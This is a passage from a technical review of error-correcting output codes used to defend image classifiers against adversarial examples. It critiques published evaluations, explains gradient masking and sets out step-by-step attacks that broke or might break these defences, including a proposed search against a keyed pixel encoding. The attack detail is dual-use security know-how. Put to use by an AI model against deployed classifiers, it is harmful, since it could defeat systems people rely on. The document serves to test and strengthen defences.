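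The third version did best under PGD on CIFAR-10, with 14.51 per cent accuracy, while an ordinary network fell to zero. But on a set of German traffic signs, its accuracy on unchanged images was only 57.85 per cent. Chou and Chen used only FGSM and PGD, adapted neither to the code, and gave no budget, so nobody can compare their figures with those of other defences. A learned codebook may also be a poor secret, because it comes from the training data and a public method, and an attacker who repeats the training could get a similar one.

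### Signs of gradient masking

A classifier can do well in a test because the attack was faulty. The most common cause is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradients don't help the attacker find them. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways defences cause it. The gradient may be missing or wrong because the classifier includes a non-differentiable step or loses numerical precision. It may vary randomly because the classifier makes random choices. Or it may vanish or explode over a very long computation. They found at least one of these problems in seven of the nine defences they examined, and not every designer had intended it.

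They also list five signs of trouble, each of them a result that a working attack could not produce:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM beats PGD, which takes many steps.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one, even though the white-box attacker can do everything the black-box attacker can.
- An attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails.
- A much larger budget does not bring many more successes.
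- Random guessing, with perhaps 100,000 tries per image, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.

An evaluator who sees any of these should fix the attack before reporting an accuracy figure. Seeing none of them is reassuring but proves little, since Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may be incomplete.

### Breaking the classifier

Verma and Swami's plot of accuracy against attack budget for MNIST suggested that their classifier was less robust than it appeared. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that accuracy was still nearly 40 per cent at ε = 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker with this budget can set every pixel to 0.5 and turn every digit into the same grey square. The classifier must then give every image the same label, which is right for only about one digit in ten. Accuracy should therefore have fallen to about 10 per cent by ε = 0.5. Verma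 and Swami had also considered the grey square, but they took the steep fall in accuracy around that budget as evidence against gradient masking, even though accuracy had not fallen far enough.

Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the implementation. The program passed each network's output through a sigmoid, took the logarithm of the combined result and fed it to softmax. The attack's cross-entropy loss then took another logarithm. These steps are mathematically valid, but together they are numerically unstable. For example, the standard sigmoid turns a raw output of 20 into 0.999999998, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The sigmoid's derivative is its value multiplied by one minus that value, so the computed derivative is exactly zero and gives the attacker no direction in which to change the input. The logarithm has the opposite problem near zero, where its derivative becomes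 enormous.

They then built a new attack in five steps:

1. They removed the sigmoid after each network and the logarithm from the combining step, so that gradients came from the raw outputs.
2. They replaced cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner margin. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, these two changes alone brought accuracy below 20 per cent.
3. They aimed at each of the nine wrong classes in turn.
4. They repeated each of these runs five times from different random starting points.
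5. They counted an attack as successful if any of PGD's 100 steps produced a wrong answer, even if the last one did not.

Accuracy fell to under 5 per cent, compared with the 57 per cent Verma and Swami had reported. The full attack takes a modest amount of computing, at most 4,500 gradient steps per image.

For a code of 1s and −1s, an attack on the raw outputs can use the score $s_k(x') = \sum_j C_{kj}\, z_j(x')$ for each class and push the changed image $x'$ in the direction that increases

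$$s_t(x') - \max_{i\neq t} s_i(x'),$$

where $t$ is the class the attacker wants. The score leaves out the squeezing function, but a raw output and its squeezed version always rise and fall together. The attacker needs this simplified classifier only for its gradients and should check every candidate image on the real one. Anyone working from the paper should also correct a misprint. Its formula for the decoder takes an arg max over distances, which would pick the farthest codeword. It should be an arg min.

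The same approach works when codewords are lists of real numbers. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked a defence that gives each class a fixed point and picks the class whose point is nearest to the network's output. Standard attacks on CIFAR-10 left it with 24 per cent accuracy. Minimising the squared distance to each wrong class's point in turn brought accuracy below 0.5 per cent at ε = 0.031. A similar attack would be the obvious next test for learned codebooks such as Chou and Chen's.

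The break also casts doubt on the results of Song and colleagues. Both of their adaptations, removing the logarithm and using a margin loss, came from this attack. Yet they measured 63.1 per cent accuracy for Verma and Swami's 16-bit classifier at ε = 0.04, while Verma and Swami had reported only 51.5 per cent using standard attacks and a smaller budget. A stronger attack with a larger budget should have lowered that figure, so Song and colleagues' attack was probably still weak. The 71.6 per cent they reported for their own classifier is therefore best read as untested.

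### Forcing a chosen class

The attack by Tramèr and colleagues succeeded if the model gave any wrong answer. In *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020) asked whether an attacker could force a particular wrong answer. They were responding to the claim that coding had cut the success rate of the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 from 100 to 29 per cent. They attribute these figures to Verma and Swami, whose own table implies a drop from 92 per cent to between 22 and 24 per cent.

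Their attack ignores the decoder and works directly on the bits. Let $t_i$ be bit $i$ of the target class's codeword, written as 1 or −1. The product $t_i z_i$ is positive when output $i$ agrees with the target. The attack looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2 - \lambda \min\Big(\min_i 2t_i z_i(x+\delta),\; c\Big).$$

The inner minimum selects the bit that agrees least with the target. The attacker works on that bit until another agrees less, and stops when every bit agrees by the margin $c$. The constant λ balances this aim against the size of the change. Zhang and colleagues chose this form because they had noticed that an attack could change one bit while hardly affecting the others.

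They tested 300 images from each of three datasets and picked a random target class for each image. Each bit had its own branch of a standard image network, and the branches shared their first six layers. The table gives the percentage of images for which the strongest version of each attack produced the target class.

| Dataset | New attack on the code | Adapted Carlini-Wagner on the code | Carlini-Wagner on one-hot |
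|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.6 | 92.6 | 100 |
| German traffic signs | 93.3 | 42.3 | 81.5 |
| MNIST | 72.3 | 57.6 | 78 |

The number of steps made a big difference. With its weakest settings, the adapted Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on only 53.6 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images, so an evaluator who stopped there would have overestimated the code's robustness. On the traffic signs, which used 32-bit codewords, the code looked fairly robust even against the strongest settings of that attack, and only the new attack showed that it was not.

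The code did make attacks a little harder, because the attacker had to change images more. These attacks set no fixed limit on the change, so its size matters as well as the success rate. Based on the image quality figures that Zhang and colleagues report, the typical change to a CIFAR-10 colour value was about 3.1 of the 256 brightness levels for the coded network and 2.6 for the one-hot network, a difference of about a fifth. For the traffic signs, the coded network required about 50% more change than the one-hot network.

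Zhang and colleagues also tested whether low confidence could reveal adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, the classifier gave unchanged images an average probability of 0.908. With the margin $c$ at zero, it gave the target class of the adversarial examples an average of only 0.546, consistent with Verma and Swami's prediction of lower confidence. When they raised the margin to 5, this average rose to 0.993, higher than for unchanged images, and the attack still worked on 82.7 per cent of images. At that margin every bit agrees with the target codeword, so even a decoder that accepted only exact matches would have accepted these images. Rejection can therefore do little against an attacker who has the codebook, though it is more important in designs that hide the codebook.

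The shared layers may have made the attack easier than it would have been on Verma and Swami's separate networks. Philippon and Gagné's results, discussed below, suggest that sharing layers makes a big difference.

### Why distant codewords do not mean distant images

If any two codewords differ in eight places, an attacker must flip at least four bits. This can require a change to the image hardly larger than the one needed to flip a single bit.

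A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that each output changes in proportion to the change in the image, that every bit is equally easy to flip, and that flipping one of them takes a change of $L_2$ size $a$. Each bit has a direction in image space in which it flips fastest. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between any two of these directions, so that ρ is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The smallest change that flips $r$ bits together then has size

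$$a\sqrt{\frac{r}{1+(r-1)\rho}}.$$

The next table gives this size as a multiple of $a$ for four, eight and 16 wrong bits. These are the smallest numbers of errors that can defeat codes with minimum distances of eight, 16 and 32.

| Cosine ρ | 4 bits | 8 bits | 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 2.17 | 2.53 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

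When all the bits respond to the same direction, flipping 16 takes no larger a perturbation than flipping one. If the directions have a pairwise cosine of 0.5, no code of any length can raise the required perturbation above 1.41 times that for a single bit. Even when the directions are at right angles, the required perturbation grows only with the square root of the number of bits. An $L_\infty$ budget can help the attacker even more, because it allows every pixel to change by ε at once. If two bits depended on entirely different parts of the picture, the attacker could target both without exceeding the budget.

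The calculation also shows where Verma and Swami's argument can fail. They assumed that a longer code moves the classes apart in output space while the network's sensitivity to the input stays about the same. If all the outputs respond to the same direction, doubling their number multiplies the distance between codewords and the overall sensitivity by the same factor, about 1.41. The two effects cancel, so the attacker needs no larger change to the input than before.

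Bit classifiers that share layers share features, so their directions are likely to be similar. Philippon and Gagné measured the effect by comparing codes in which each set of early layers fed four binary classifiers, two or only one. They attacked the resulting classifiers with several adapted versions of PGD, similar to Tramèr and colleagues' attack. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, under the most successful $L_\infty$ attack on each classifier at ε = 0.031.

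| Code length | Four bits share layers | Two bits share layers | No sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.4 | 7.1 | 26.4 |
| 32 | 3.3 | 11.7 | 25.0 |
| 64 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 23.6 |

Separate networks made a large difference. Longer codes did not help these networks, even though the 64-bit code can correct 15 wrong bits and the 16-bit code only three. Under an $L_2$ attack with a budget of 1.0, accuracy with separate networks fell from 27.0 per cent with the 16-bit code to 16.3 per cent with the 64-bit code. Philippon and Gagné think the shorter code did better because its columns were further apart.

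They also counted how many bits each attack had flipped. With shared layers, the most common number was the full distance between two codewords, so the attack had often turned the output into another class's codeword. With separate networks, the counts were lower and more spread out, with a small peak around four for the 16-bit code, the fewest flips that can cause an error. The decoder could still correct as many wrong bits as the code guarantees, but the successful attacks flipped more.

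Song and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about sharing layers. Their 30 classifiers kept 71.6 per cent accuracy under PGD when they shared most of their layers and 51.1 per cent when they shared none. The version without sharing was also less accurate on unchanged images, at 79.2 per cent compared with 85.1. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since that version had almost 17 times as many weights. However, a weak attack cannot show which design is more robust, and Philippon and Gagné's attacks were closer to the one that broke Verma and Swami's classifier.

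### Separate networks and adversarial training

A public code with separate networks gives some real protection. Philippon and Gagné compared theirs with an ensemble of 16 ordinary networks that averaged their predictions, and at least one attack brought that ensemble's accuracy almost to zero. So the benefit comes from giving the networks different tasks, not just from having 16 of them. When Philippon and Gagné checked for gradient masking, accuracy fell to about zero at ε = 0.08, as it should if the attack works.

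Even so, 26.4 per cent is probably too high. It is the accuracy under the single most successful attack, and a stricter test would count only the images that survive every attack. The attacks also accepted any wrong class instead of targeting each of the nine in turn. Targeting each class was one of the steps Tramèr and colleagues used to reduce accuracy from just under 20 per cent to under 5.

Philippon and Gagné improved accuracy under attack by adding adversarial training. Song and colleagues had trained on examples that fooled the whole classifier, which may leave many of the individual networks unaffected. Philippon and Gagné instead made separate adversarial examples for each network, targeting the bit that network predicts. With two PGD steps per training example, accuracy under their early-stopping PGD attack was 41.6 per cent, compared with 34.2 per cent when the training examples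 targeted the whole classifier. With five steps it rose to 44.2 per cent, but accuracy on unchanged images dropped to 75.2 per cent.

These figures are close to the 46 or 47 per cent that Mądry and colleagues' single adversarially trained network kept without any code. The comparison is rough because that network was much larger, but it gives no sign that the code adds anything to good adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many other defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. One reason is that a defence that hides gradients also weakens the attack used to generate the training examples.

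All CIFAR-10 results from before 2025 are out of date as measures of what is possible. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests published models with AutoAttack, the best networks had passed 70 per cent accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255 by 2024. Anyone proposing a code today should compare it with the current leader there rather than with the 47 per cent of 2018. A defender with a hidden codebook can also use adversarial training, which will still provide protection if the codebook leaks.

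## Building a classifier with a hidden codebook

Zhang and colleagues had the codebook, and refusing to name a class when the output matched no codeword did little to stop them. An attacker without the codebook doesn't know which bit strings the decoder accepts, so a failed attempt is more likely to end in a refusal than in a wrong class. Two teams have built classifiers on this principle and published enough detail for others to follow. In both cases, much of the protection that appeared in tests may not come from the secret.

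### Detection by invalid codewords

Any code with more bits than it needs leaves some strings unused. Five bits give 32 strings, so a codebook for ten classes leaves 22 unused. Twenty bits give more than a million strings. If adversarial examples produced random bits, a decoder that requires an exact match would accept about 31 per cent of them with a five-bit code and about one in 100,000 with a 20-bit code.

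Real outputs are much less random than that, because a slightly altered picture of a dog keeps most of a dog's features. The hope is that an attack will change only some of the bits, leaving a combination that fits no class. A detector of this kind needs no adversarial examples for training, so it isn't tuned to particular attacks. Shi and colleagues use a looser version, which refuses to classify an input only when its output differs from the nearest codeword in more than a set fraction of the bits.

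### The key-based network

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network*, compare a class label to a plaintext message and its codeword to the encrypted version. The method is public and the table of codewords is the key. They built their classifier for MNIST in four steps:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the 60,000 training images. It had three convolutional layers, a fully connected layer and a softmax output.
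2. They drew a random codeword for each digit.
3. They replaced the output layer with one that has an output for each bit, and retrained the network to produce the codewords.
4. At test time, they accepted an answer only if the output matched a codeword exactly.

For $n$ images and $t$ bits, the retraining minimises the squared loss

$$L = \frac{1}{nt}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{t}\big(f_j(x_i)-c_j(y_i)\big)^2,$$

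where $f_j(x_i)$ is output $j$ for image $x_i$ and $c_j(y_i)$ is the matching bit of the correct codeword. The formula in the paper has a minus sign in front, which anyone copying it should remove, since minimising that version would drive the outputs away from the codewords.

The exact-match rule reduced accuracy only slightly, from 99.25 per cent on unchanged test images for the ordinary network to 98.62 per cent for the keyed network. The keyed network's remaining 1.38 per cent includes both refusals and wrong answers.

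Zhao and colleagues then made adversarial examples with FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, which finds a nearby class boundary by repeatedly approximating the network as linear. The table gives their results in per cent. The last column is 100 minus the detection rate.

| Attack | Success against the ordinary network | Detection rate of the keyed network | Wrong class from the keyed network |
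|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 49.60 | 96.26 | 3.74 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 88.52 | 99.31 | 0.69 |
| DeepFool | 99.35 | 97.83 | 2.17 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 100 | 95.66 | 4.34 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0.1 | 100 | 94.86 | 5.14 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0.2 | 100 | 94.14 | 5.86 |

Zhao and colleagues used "detection" in an unusually broad sense, counting an adversarial example as detected if the keyed network either rejected it or classified it correctly. Both outcomes defeat the attacker, so the last column is a fair measure of failure. But the detection rate doesn't measure how often the codewords led the network to reject an example. A keyed network that never rejected an image could still score 95 per cent by classifying 95 per cent of the examples correctly.

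The attacks targeted the ordinary network, so their images could easily fail to fool another one. At κ = 0, the Carlini-Wagner attack stops as soon as an image crosses the ordinary network's boundary, and a network with a slightly different boundary may still classify the image correctly. Even raising κ from 0 to 0.2 increased the share of wrong answers by about a third. Zhao and colleagues didn't try the high values that Carlini and Wagner recommend for testing transfer.

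### What the MNIST tests leave out

None of these attacks used the codebook, so every figure in the table would have been the same if Zhao and colleagues had published it beforehand. The experiment therefore measures how well adversarial examples transfer from an ordinary network to one with random codewords. It provides no evidence about the value of keeping those codewords secret.

Zhao and colleagues didn't try the obvious attack on a public method, which is to make adversarial examples on a keyed network with a different random codebook. They also didn't count how many of the adversarial examples a second ordinary network classifies correctly. This simple control would have needed no further training, because they had already trained three more ordinary networks with different architectures.

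For a different comparison, they fed 10,000 images of random pixels to those three networks and counted how often each gave the same answer as the original network. They did the same with 10,000 noisy digits, made by adding 100 patterns of heavy noise to each of 100 test images.

| Network | Agreement on random pixels | Agreement on noisy digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network 2 | 4,826 | 9,807 |
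| Ordinary network 3 | 5,748 | 9,663 |
| Ordinary network 4 | 3,763 | 9,373 |
| Keyed network | 0 | 1,948 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the keyed network has learned a different mapping from images to classes, so adversarial examples will rarely transfer to it. They use the same argument to distinguish their method from gradient masking, which hides the directions in which an image is vulnerable but doesn't change them. However, a network that picked digits at random would have agreed with the original on about 1,000 of the random images. The keyed network agreed on none, which suggests that it refused them all. It probably refused most of the noisy digits too, although the ordinary networks still gave consistent answers on them. Refusing random noise is useful, but it doesn't show that the network would resist adversarial changes, which are not random.

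Longer codes improved detection. Zhao and colleagues tried seven lengths between 5 and 60 bits, and the detection rate exceeded 97 per cent for all three attacks when the code had more than 40 bits. Accuracy on unchanged images fell from 98.7 per cent at five bits to 97.7 per cent at 60. They attribute the better detection to longer codes being harder to decipher, but no attack in the experiment tried to decipher the code. A simpler explanation is that an exact match becomes harder as the number of bits grows, whether or not the code is secret.

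If the bits failed independently, a code 12 times as long would have an accuracy of about $0.987^{12}$, or 85 per cent. Actual accuracy is 97.7 per cent, so the bits tend to fail on the same images. This keeps false rejections low, but it also gives less reason to expect that an attack will flip only some of the bits.

Zhao and colleagues' threat model lets the attacker know every weight except those of the new output layer. This attacker can change a picture of a 3 until the last hidden layer responds as it does to a real 8. The output layer then produces the codeword for 8, even though the attacker doesn't know that codeword. For the secret codebook to help, the builder must therefore keep all the retrained weights secret, not just those of the last layer.

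The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), one of the few independent assessments of the design, points out that Zhao and colleagues used small networks and small datasets. It also calls the results against adaptive attacks good, but all three attacks were standard ones aimed at the ordinary network.

### The pseudorandom classifier

Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Universal Detection of Adversarial Examples via Pseudorandom Classifiers*, combine random codewords with a second secret at the input. Their classifier never sees the original pixel values. It takes each colour value $x_i$, a number from 0 to 255, and computes

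$$E(x_i) = \text{SHA-256}(k \,\|\, x_i),$$

where $k$ is a 128-bit key and ‖ means that the two strings are joined. The hash is 32 bytes long, and the classifier scales each byte to a number between 0 and 1. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels becomes an array of 28 by 28 by 32 numbers. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Zhu and colleagues used SHA-512 and a 256-bit key, which gives 64 numbers for each colour value.

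Every pixel goes through the same function, so two pixels of equal brightness always get the same numbers. Shapes and patches of even colour therefore survive, and the network can learn from them. Zhu and colleagues mapped the pixels that most influenced an answer and found that they lay mostly on the object. But brightness levels 127 and 128, which look identical to a person, get unrelated numbers. This made the first versions much less accurate than ordinary classifiers. Randomly altering the training images and adding a little noise to the encoded values reduced this difference but did not eliminate it.

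The network has one output for each bit of the codeword, and training minimises the cross-entropy of each bit. At test time, the decoder applies a sigmoid to each output, then rounds values above 0.9 to 1, values below 0.1 to 0 and everything else to 0.5. It sums the absolute differences between these rounded values and each class's codeword, and picks the class with the smallest sum unless that sum exceeds a threshold τ.

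For most datasets τ is zero, so every bit must be both correct and confident, which means each raw output must be more than 2.2 from zero on the correct side. This rule is stricter than rounding each bit, but an attacker with the codebook can aim to satisfy it. In their successful attacks, Zhang and colleagues set a margin that pushed every raw output at least 2.5 past zero. In one of the paper's descriptions, the decoder accepts only distances less than τ. It would then reject every input when τ is zero, so a builder should also accept distances equal to τ.

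Zhu and colleagues run several classifiers side by side, usually three, each with its own codebook and pixel key. If classifier $i$ rejects an invalid image with probability $p_i$, they calculate that the ensemble detects it with probability

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{K}(1-p_i).$$

Three classifiers that each reject 40 per cent of invalid images will reject 78 per cent as an ensemble, but only if they fail independently. An attacker will look for images that fool all three at once. If the classifiers always fail together, the ensemble detects only 40 per cent.

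Adding classifiers also lowered accuracy on unchanged images. Zhu and colleagues compared their method with three other detectors, adjusted to have similar accuracy. Their method's false rejection rate was about the same as that of GAT, which trains a detector for each class on adversarial examples. It was usually higher than the rates of feature squeezing, which compares a network's outputs before and after simplifying the image, and NIC, which checks for unusual activity inside the network. Zhu and colleagues list the remaining loss of accuracy on difficult datasets as a limitation.

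### How much the codebook hides

The codewords for each dataset have a fixed number of ones. The next table shows how many such codewords exist and the randomness in assigning them to classes, in bits per classifier. Imagenette is a ten-class set of larger photographs.

| Dataset | Classes | Codeword length | Ones | Possible codewords | Randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CIFAR-10, Imagenette | 10 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 22 |
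| German traffic signs | 43 | 8 | 4 | 70 | 239 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50 | 2 | 1,225 | 1,020 |

There are ten ways to place two ones in five positions. With ten classes, the codebook must use all of them, so an attacker already knows every valid codeword. Only the assignment to classes is secret, and there are $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ possible assignments, or about 22 bits. A computer can list them all in seconds. Zhao and colleagues' illustration uses seven-bit codewords, and choosing ten different codewords of that length at random gives almost 70 bits.

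The five-bit code is also weak at detecting errors. Two codewords that share a one, such as 11000 and 10100, differ in only two places, so the minimum distance is 2. Exact matching always catches a single wrong bit, because the result has one or three ones instead of two. With two wrong bits, six of the ten possible combinations produce another valid codeword. To cause such an error, the attacker has to turn one feature off and another on, and doesn't need the codebook to know this.

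Three classifiers together do better than one. Their five-bit codewords combine into 15-bit codewords, and those of any two classes differ in at least six bits. To get a consistent answer, an attacker must make all three networks produce the same wrong class. This benefit comes from redundancy and would exist even if the codeword tables were public.

The other two codes also have a minimum distance of 2, because there aren't enough codewords further apart for so many classes. For CIFAR-100, this makes the threshold of 3 look too high. As described, the threshold applies to each classifier separately. An output of 50 zeros is at distance 2 from every codeword, so the decoder would accept it and have to break a tie between all 100 classes. Turning off one of the two ones in a codeword usually creates a tie between several classes. A builder should check the threshold against the minimum distance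 before training, and could use codewords with more ones to increase that distance.

### The same attack with and without the key

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that white-box attackers can defeat the codewords by optimising towards a valid class, and they added the pixel encoding to stop this. Their white-box tests don't measure the value of a hidden codebook, because the attacker has both the network's weights and the codebooks. Only each classifier's key $k$ can still be secret, and the attacker has it in one version of the test but not in the other.

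The attack encodes the image, then runs PGD or the Carlini-Wagner method on the encoded numbers for 100 steps. The result is usually not the encoding of any real image, so the attacker replaces each changed block with the brightness level within the perturbation budget whose encoding is nearest. An attacker without the key uses a random one throughout. Zhu and colleagues targeted each wrong class in turn and adapted both loss functions to the codewords, as Tramèr and colleagues recommend.

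They report an error rate, the share of altered images within the budget that the ensemble assigns to a wrong class without rejecting them. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, they exclude correct classifications from their detection rate. Their error rates include these:

| Dataset | Attack | Key unknown | Key known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 0.017 |
| CIFAR-100 | Carlini-Wagner | 0.0191 | 0.0195 |

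If a secret works like a cryptographic key, an attack should succeed only when the attacker knows the secret. If the attack fails equally badly either way, something else is stopping it. The classifier may be robust, or it may be masking its gradients.

Keeping the key secret explains almost none of the protection against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-100. Zhu and colleagues' description suggests that they altered 1,000 images and tried 99 wrong classes for each, making 99,000 attempts. The difference between success rates of 0.0191 and 0.0195 is therefore about 40 attempts, which is less than the sampling error. PGD did better with the key on CIFAR-100, and on MNIST the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded only with it. Secrecy therefore has some effect, but most of the protection remains unexplained because even attackers who had the key seldom succeeded.

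An evaluator also needs the error rate without an attack to interpret such figures. Zhu and colleagues drew their test images at random, so the ensemble probably misclassified some of them before any attack. Such an image counts as an error for all 99 target classes even if the attack leaves it unchanged. An error rate of 1.9 per cent without an attack could therefore produce both CIFAR-100 figures, even if the attack never fooled the ensemble.

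The error rate may also make the classifier look safer than it is, because it counts attempts rather than images. An error rate of 0.0195 over 99 targets means nearly two wrong answers per image on average. Only about 2 per cent of the images would be vulnerable if these errors all fell on the same few images, but every image would be if they were spread evenly. For MNIST, with nine targets, a rate of 0.017 could mean that anywhere from 1.7 to 15.3 per cent of images are vulnerable. Such a rate is not enough to calculate robust accuracy, so a builder should record results by image.

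The test without the key is even weaker, because the attacker feeds images encoded with a random key to a network that has learned a different encoding. The input is meaningless to that network, so its gradients carry no useful information about the real image. A sensible attacker would instead choose a key, train a new classifier with it and attack that classifier. Zhu and colleagues trained substitute classifiers with the target's own codebooks but left out the pixel encoding. On the traffic signs, this raised the error rate from zero to about 0.02.

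### The reply on gradient masking

Zhu and colleagues say openly that the encoding makes gradients useless for generating adversarial examples. They argue that the usual ways around gradient masking don't work here, and consider the three techniques Athalye and colleagues used to break other defences.

Averaging gradients over many random draws doesn't help an attacker who has the key, because the encoding is fixed once the defender has chosen the key.

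Another technique keeps the real classifier for computing answers but replaces the non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Zhu and colleagues fitted a polynomial through all 256 brightness levels for each of the 32 output bytes. The gradients of one polynomial ranged from $10^{-200}$ to $10^{200}$, so they concluded that the technique doesn't apply. But a polynomial forced through 256 unrelated values will swing wildly between them, so the result shows that this approximation is bad, but not whether a better one exists.

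The remaining technique restricts the search to valid inputs. Zhu and colleagues tried this by converting the encoded numbers back to real brightness levels after every step. This version did about as well as their original attack when both used PGD, but worse when both used the Carlini-Wagner method, so they judged the original attack stronger.

The conversion itself probably stopped both attacks. Two unrelated blocks of 32 numbers between 0 and 1 are typically about 2.3 apart in Euclidean distance. Unless the attack moves a block at least half that distance towards another valid block, the nearest brightness level is still the original one. On MNIST, Zhu and colleagues found that PGD changed about 90 per cent of the encoded values and changed the predicted label more than 99 per cent of the time, but converting the result back gave almost exactly the original image. When they forced every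 altered block to become a different brightness level, PGD was only slightly more successful, perhaps because the nearest alternative has little to do with the direction of the attack's change.

An attacker with the key doesn't need a smooth approximation. The whole encoding is a table with 256 rows, one for each brightness level. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the 32 numbers that encode colour value $x_i$. Replacing $x_i$ with another level $v$ changes the loss by roughly

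$$\big(E(v)-E(x_i)\big)\cdot g_i .$$

At a budget of 8/255, each colour value has at most 17 permitted levels, including its current one. A single gradient computation lets the attacker estimate the effect of every permitted change to a 32 by 32 colour image, about 52,000 options, and pick the most promising ones. These estimates will often be wrong because the blocks are so far apart, so the attacker should change a few values at a time and keep only the changes that help. Zhu and colleagues didn't try this search, so it's unknown whether it would break their classifier, but it would test the encoding much more directly than rounding does.

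An evaluator also needs a different check for a faulty attack, because a classifier that can refuse may reject the grey square that exposed the problem in Verma and Swami's classifier. An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it with a real photograph of the target class, so the success rate of a targeted attack should approach the classifier's ordinary accuracy as the limit on changes is raised. If the rate stays near zero as the limit rises, the attack is faulty.

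### What Theorem 1 proves

Zhu and colleagues also claim to prove that white-box attackers gain only a negligible advantage in making adversarial examples. Let $y = \varphi(k,x)$ be the encoding of image $x$, and suppose that an attack on the encoded numbers produces $y+\delta'$. Their Theorem 1 states that

$$\Pr[X=x+\delta \mid Y=y+\delta'] = \Pr[X=x+\delta] \pm \nu,$$

where $\nu$ is negligibly small. Put simply, knowing the altered encoding should hardly help the attacker find the adversarial image.

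The proof counts possible encodings. A brightness level is one byte, so there are 256 of them, while a block of $t$ bytes has $256^t$ possible values. If the encoding is random, a given block corresponds to a brightness level with probability $2^{-8(t-1)}$, which is $2^{-248}$ for 32 bytes. If the block doesn't correspond to one, the proof treats it as independent of the adversarial image.

The probability of $2^{-248}$ is correct for a block chosen at random. It doesn't apply to an attacker who has the key, because they can limit their choice to the 256 valid blocks, and every result then corresponds to a real image.

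The claim of independence is also too strong. A block with no exact match may still be closer to some valid blocks than to others, which can give the attacker information. Zhu and colleagues argue that nobody can learn an approximate inverse of a pseudorandom function, but anyone with the key can find the nearest valid block in only 256 comparisons. Their own attack does this, and it produced a few adversarial examples on MNIST.

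More importantly, the theorem doesn't depend on the classifier, the codewords or the budget, so it would hold even for a network that misclassified every slightly altered image. It rules out one careless way of searching for adversarial examples but doesn't limit how many exist. An attacker who changes real images and checks the resulting labels doesn't need to reverse the encoding.

Zhu and colleagues ran an attack of this kind, HopSkipJump, with up to 10,000 queries per image. It starts from an image of another class and moves towards the original while staying on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The attack generally needed larger changes to fool their ensemble than to fool the other detectors, which suggests some resistance. But they measured only the median size of the change, so the result doesn't show how often the attack would fail if that size were limited.

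An attacker doesn't need the 128-bit key $k$, which SHA-256 protects, because the classifier uses the table of 256 blocks. Anyone who obtains that table can encode any image. Taran and colleagues conceded a similar weakness in their own keyed block. With this codebook, one known image and its encoding would reveal the block for every brightness level in the image.

### Independent tests

Nobody appears to have published an independent attack on either classifier. This is weak evidence of security, since few researchers may have tried. The closest published attack, by Zhang and colleagues, targets public codes. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) reports that keyed defences more generally are not robust to black-box attacks such as Square, even when the key stays secret.

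The most important missing test would take anyone rebuilding either design a few extra training runs. It involves training several classifiers with different keys and codebooks, holding one out, making adversarial examples that fool all the others, and counting how often those examples produce an accepted wrong answer from the held-out classifier. Repeating the count with a group of ordinary networks would show how much the codewords and the pixel encoding reduce transfer.

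## Estimating how much security a hidden code gives

A hidden code resists attack better when image changes that fool networks trained with other codebooks rarely fool the networks in use. Shi and colleagues built a formal argument around how often this happens, apparently the only published security argument for hidden codewords. They reason that if a change often fails to fool one network trained on a random split of the classes, it will almost never fool a large ensemble of such networks. The argument holds against an attacker who sends no queries, but its treatment of queries has a gap. With only ten classes, the secret may add little.

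### The random ensemble

The defender gives each of the $N$ classes a codeword of $M$ signs, setting each sign to 1 or −1 by a separate fair coin toss. For each position in the code, the defender relabels every training image with its class's sign at that position and trains a separate binary network on the result. At test time the $M$ networks produce a string of signs. The decoder finds the nearest codeword and returns its class if the string differs from it in fewer than $Mr$ signs, where $r$ is the rejection threshold as a share of the code length. Otherwise it rejects the input. With $M = 200$ and $r = 0.05$, it accepts up to nine wrong signs.

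The attacker knows everything except the coin tosses and sees only the final answers. The target is one fixed image that the ensemble classifies correctly, such as a photograph of the attacker's face. The attacker may send $Q$ queries and must then produce a change $\rho$ to the image, within the perturbation budget, that makes the ensemble return a wrong class. A refusal counts as a success for the defender.

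The attacker must choose all $Q$ queries before seeing any answers. The attacker can therefore train a substitute model on one round of labels, but cannot use the usual method of choosing each round of queries based on earlier answers.

### From one network to two hundred

Shi and colleagues reduce the security of the ensemble to a simpler problem. An attacker is given an image of class $y$ and a target class $t$, and must find a change to the image that flips the output of a network they can't query. That network is trained on a random column that gives $y$ and $t$ opposite signs. Let δ be the rate at which the change fails, averaged over all such columns.

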